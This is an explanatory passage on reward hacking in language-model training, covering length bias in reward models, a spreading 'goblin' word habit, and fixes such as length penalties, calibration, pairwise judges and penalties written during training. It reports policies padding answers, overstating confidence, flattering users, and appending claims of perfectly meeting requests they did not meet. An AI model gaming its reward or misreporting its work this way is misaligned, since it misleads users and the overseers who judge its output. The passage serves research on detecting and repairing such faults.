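A team can make controlled edits like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues to its own answers, and score each answer before and after the change. Suppose many answers from late in training end with an offer of further help. The team deletes the offer from 100 of them, and the reward falls by 0.5 on average. By the Bradley-Terry formula, readers should choose the version with the offer about 62% of the time. If blind raters choose it only 40% of the time, the offer raises the reward but makes readers less likely to choose the answer. A deletion leaves the remaining wording unchanged, unlike a rewrite by a language model.

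In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how answer length affected five reward models on school mathematics questions. They had a language model expand correct answers from about 171 words to about 477, then checked how often each reward model scored the correct answer above an incorrect one. The added words should not affect that choice. An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct answers were short, but usually picked them once they were padded. Several newer models were more likely to prefer a wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. A team should therefore test whether its reward favours length before correcting for it.

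Knowing what to edit is harder when nobody suspects the feature. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common. Some months later, with GPT-5.4, the company noticed that the words appeared mostly in answers to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin".

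OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. But an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness, so the words themselves may not have raised the score. Replacing only the metaphor and scoring the answer again would have separated the effect of the words from the effect of the playfulness.

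The reward applied only under the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins also increased by nearly the same proportion when that personality was off. OpenAI thinks later training spread the habit by reusing the model's own outputs as examples. The company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and had the habit too, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to the prompt of its coding tool. A team that removes a reward for closing offers of help should likewise search its training data for such offers. OpenAI does not report a blind comparison of answers from before and after these changes.

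### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Developers can return to an earlier checkpoint without first diagnosing why blind preference fell. Human votes support the idea that a less optimised policy can be better. In the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues, raters preferred lightly optimised policies to heavily optimised ones, although these policies came from separate training runs rather than checkpoints of one run.

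In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) give figures for checkpoints within a run. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. Each task had its own reward model, built on people's preferences. On both tasks, the reward kept rising while the score on an outside benchmark peaked and then fell. The table also includes runs with penalties that a language model wrote during training, a repair described below.

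| | Counselling benchmark | Story benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 58.9 |
| Reward alone, step 200 | 3.37 | 54.8 |
| With penalties, best checkpoint | 3.92 | 62.1 |
| With penalties, step 200 | 3.80 | 60.5 |

Going back to the best checkpoint recovers roughly three quarters of what the penalties gained at step 200, and the team only needs to have saved that checkpoint. The true share is probably a little lower, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. Going back also doesn't correct the reward, so if the team resumes training from that checkpoint with the same reward, it should expect the same decline.

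### Charging for length

A length penalty subtracts a charge for every token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with the reward

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens)/100.

They ran the training four times at each of three values of λ.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
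| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers and did not change multiple-choice accuracy, but at λ = 8 the model got far more trivia questions wrong. The size of the drop in trivia accuracy is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the 41% figure runs from 29% to 52%. The model's stated confidence also became a less reliable indicator of whether it was right.

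Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When training stops rewarding one feature, the policy shifts towards another that also raises the reward, in this case confidence. A plausible reason is that the reward model penalises hedging. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, the accuracy of their five reward models fell by 22.6% on average, and one of those models supplied the reward in this experiment. Hedging also adds words, so a length penalty discourages it further.

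The experiment is better evidence of the damage than of this explanation. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, while trivia accuracy fell by 15. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether confidence raised the reward in these runs, and they used one policy, one reward model and no human raters.

The strength of the penalty seems to matter a good deal. Training without a penalty had added only 12 tokens to the average answer. The weaker penalty brought answers back to about their original length, with a drop in accuracy small enough to be chance. The stronger one cut them well below that length. TikTok improved relevance with a mild penalty that applied only to search queries longer than 25 tokens. A sensible default is to penalize only length beyond that of the best earlier checkpoint.

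A length penalty could also encourage flattery, because replies that agree with the user tend to be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after adjustment for the model and the post. In the researchers' training runs, however, the model did not become significantly more likely to change its answer when a user objected.

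### Separating length from quality

In *ODIN* (2024), the reward model has two output heads that each score the answer. Training fits the sum of the two scores to the votes and pushes the first score to follow length as closely as possible and the second to be uncorrelated with length. The developer then discards the first head and trains the policy on the second. Shen and colleagues did something similar with a separate small scorer.

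A separate length head works well if readers chose long answers for their length. If they chose them for the extra detail, some of the credit for detail may go to the length head and be lost when that head is discarded. Bu and colleagues (2025), whose results Lamparth and colleagues summarize, tested two-headed reward models and models trained on length-balanced data. Both methods weakened the link between reward and length, but they also made the reward model worse at predicting preferences and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators had favoured the longer answer. A policy trained on such a reward would probably do worst when someone asks for a thorough explanation.

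### Subtracting a length curve

Post-hoc reward calibration, a method from 2025, leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects its scores. The developer plots reward against length for a large set of answers, fits a smooth curve, and subtracts the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's reward. The corrected score measures how far an answer scored above or below others of about the same length.

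The curve mixes answers to different prompts, but best-of-n sampling chooses among answers to one prompt. The invented figures below show how this mismatch can cause problems. They use a straight-line correction for simplicity.

| Prompt | Words | Reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Simple | 200 | 1.2 | 0.08 |
| Complex | 400 | 2.8 | 0.56 |
| Complex | 500 | 3.0 | 0.20 |

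The best-fitting line rises by 0.0056 per word, mostly because the complex prompt has both longer answers and higher rewards. After the correction, reward and length have no correlation across the four answers. But on each prompt the longer answer used to lead by 0.20 and now trails by 0.36, so the reward now disfavors length more strongly than it used to favor it.

Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern in real reward models. They applied the method to five, using each to select the best of 64 answers to each of 512 prompts. Across all answers, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, which looks like a success. The next table shows the correlation among answers to the same prompt and the length-adjusted rate at which a judge model preferred the answer selected with the corrected reward to the one selected with the original.

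| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Win rate of the corrected choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.17 | +0.05 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | 51.2% |

In three of the four newer models, the reward was more strongly correlated with length than before, and it favoured shorter answers. The effect on quality was mixed and small. The win rate fell clearly below 50% for two models and rose above it for two. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the largest reversal but was one of the two that improved, so even the correlation within prompts is a poor guide to whether the chosen answers are better. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of AllenAI's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while accuracy for the other four models changed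 by less than a percentage point.

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal state instead. They average its internal activity on padded answers, subtract the average on concise ones, and remove the resulting direction before the model computes a score. In the same test, this brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five models. The win rate was between 51.5% and 54.4% for four of them, but only 46.2% for AllenAI's, which had slightly favoured shorter answers before the correction. Again, no human raters compared the choices.

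### Why testing the reward model is not enough

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot in general reveal whether a correction will help, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. A simplified version of their argument needs only three features, each with a variance of 1: length ℓ, confidence c and quality q. The true reward is q, the faulty reward is ℓ + c + q, and the correction removes ℓ. If the features are normally distributed in the starting policy's answers, and β is the weight of the KL penalty, removing ℓ changes the trained policy's averages by

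change in quality = −Cov(ℓ, q)/β,

change in confidence = −Cov(ℓ, c)/β,

where the covariances, which measure how far two features rise together, come from the starting policy.

Suppose the starting policy's longer answers tend to be better, with a covariance of 0.5 between length and quality. Removing the reward for length then lowers average quality by 0.5/β. If its longer answers tend to be worse, with a covariance of −0.5, the same correction raises average quality by 0.5/β. The test answers are identical in both cases because they come from another source. The formula for confidence also fits the trivia experiment. Hedged answers tend to be longer and less confident, so Cov(ℓ, c) is negative and removing a reward for length should raise confidence.

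The remedy is to examine answers the policy writes after training on the corrected reward, and to measure features besides length. Lamparth and colleagues suggest measuring at least confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed was reported with enough information to rule out that the policy had moved to a different fault.

### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

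Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the form of the reward when they trained *Writing-Zero*, a writing model from Alibaba. They had seen policies append long explanations of how perfectly an answer met the user's request, even when it didn't. They trained a judge model to read two answers, write out principles for that kind of request, criticise both answers and score each from 0 to 10. During training, the policy writes a group of answers to a prompt, and the algorithm picks one at random as the reference. Each of the other answers earns +1 if the judge scores it above the reference and −1 otherwise.

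Giving +1 to any answer that beats the reference, whatever the margin, limits how much reward padding can add. But if the judge prefers the longer of two equally good answers, the longer one still gets +1, and the policy still learns to write more. The format also removes a warning sign, because there is no longer a rising reward curve to compare with the votes. The policy's answers are always judged against its own, so its average reward stays roughly level whether the writing gets better or worse.

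Jia and colleagues say that their model improved steadily and resisted reward hacking much better than one trained on single scores. They support this with training curves that show the score from another reward model. A blind comparison of the two policies would be more convincing, particularly if it recorded the length of each answer.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues keep the reward model and add penalties for faults as they appear. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their rewards and looks for undesirable habits in the answers that training is about to reinforce. It can add one penalty at a time to a list. A smaller judge model checks every answer against the list and subtracts 0.5 points from its reward for each habit it finds. A penalty stays on the list until the sampled answers stop triggering it.

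In the counselling runs, this produced 20 penalties. Without them, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and over 90% of replies at the end of training had at least one of the 20 faults. Replies averaged more than four faults each, compared with fewer than two when the penalties applied, and were also longer. In the story runs without penalties, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

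The policies trained with penalties had lower rewards but higher benchmark scores. In counselling, the same language model wrote the penalties and marked the benchmark, which could have favoured the penalized policy. When a different model marked the benchmark, the gap at step 200 was slightly larger, at 4.06 to 3.54, though that marker was also a language model.

The team also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs in which an answer with one of the known faults lost to a good answer without any, and retrained the model on about 45,000 pairs in all. Its accuracy on test votes hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained on it still improved and then declined on the benchmark, but its faults were now mostly different ones that nobody had planned for. This is the strongest evidence here for substitution in a broad sense. The penalties can respond to new faults,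 but only after a fault has become common enough to show up among 32 answers.

### Voting again

Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment that repaired a reward model by retraining it on contrasting instructions. The model's accuracy on test votes changed by at most one point, but human raters found the resulting policy more useful than the one trained on the original reward, by 57.8% to 50.9%. The repair did not target length, but the result shows that votes can reveal an improvement that does not show up in a test of the reward model.

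A win in a blind comparison would be much better evidence that a repair aimed at padding worked than a drop in the correlation between reward and length would be. The correlation can fall because the reward no longer favors padding, because it no longer favors useful detail, or because of how the calculation mixes prompts. If the team trains two policies from the same starting model, on the same prompts and for the same number of steps, and changes only the reward, then the repair very probably caused any clear difference in votes. If the repaired policy wins with shorter answers, readers were willing to do without the missing words.

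The team should run blind comparisons of the repaired policy against both the checkpoint that raters rejected and the best earlier checkpoint. Beating the rejected checkpoint is not enough, because the team could release the best earlier one without repairing anything. The prompts must be new, because the team chose the repair after studying answers to the old ones.

Some of the prompts should call for a long answer, such as a request for a full week's meal plan with a shopping list. Someone should label these before seeing any answers, and the team should report the win rate on them separately. Suppose that 20% of prompts call for a long answer, and that the repaired policy wins 35% of votes on these and 58% on the others. Its overall win rate is 53%, which looks like a modest success even though the repair has harmed the answers that needed to be long. Detecting a true rate of 35% takes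 about 85 votes, and a random sample would need some 425 prompts to include that many. Deliberately collecting 85 long-answer prompts and weighting the results afterwards takes less work.
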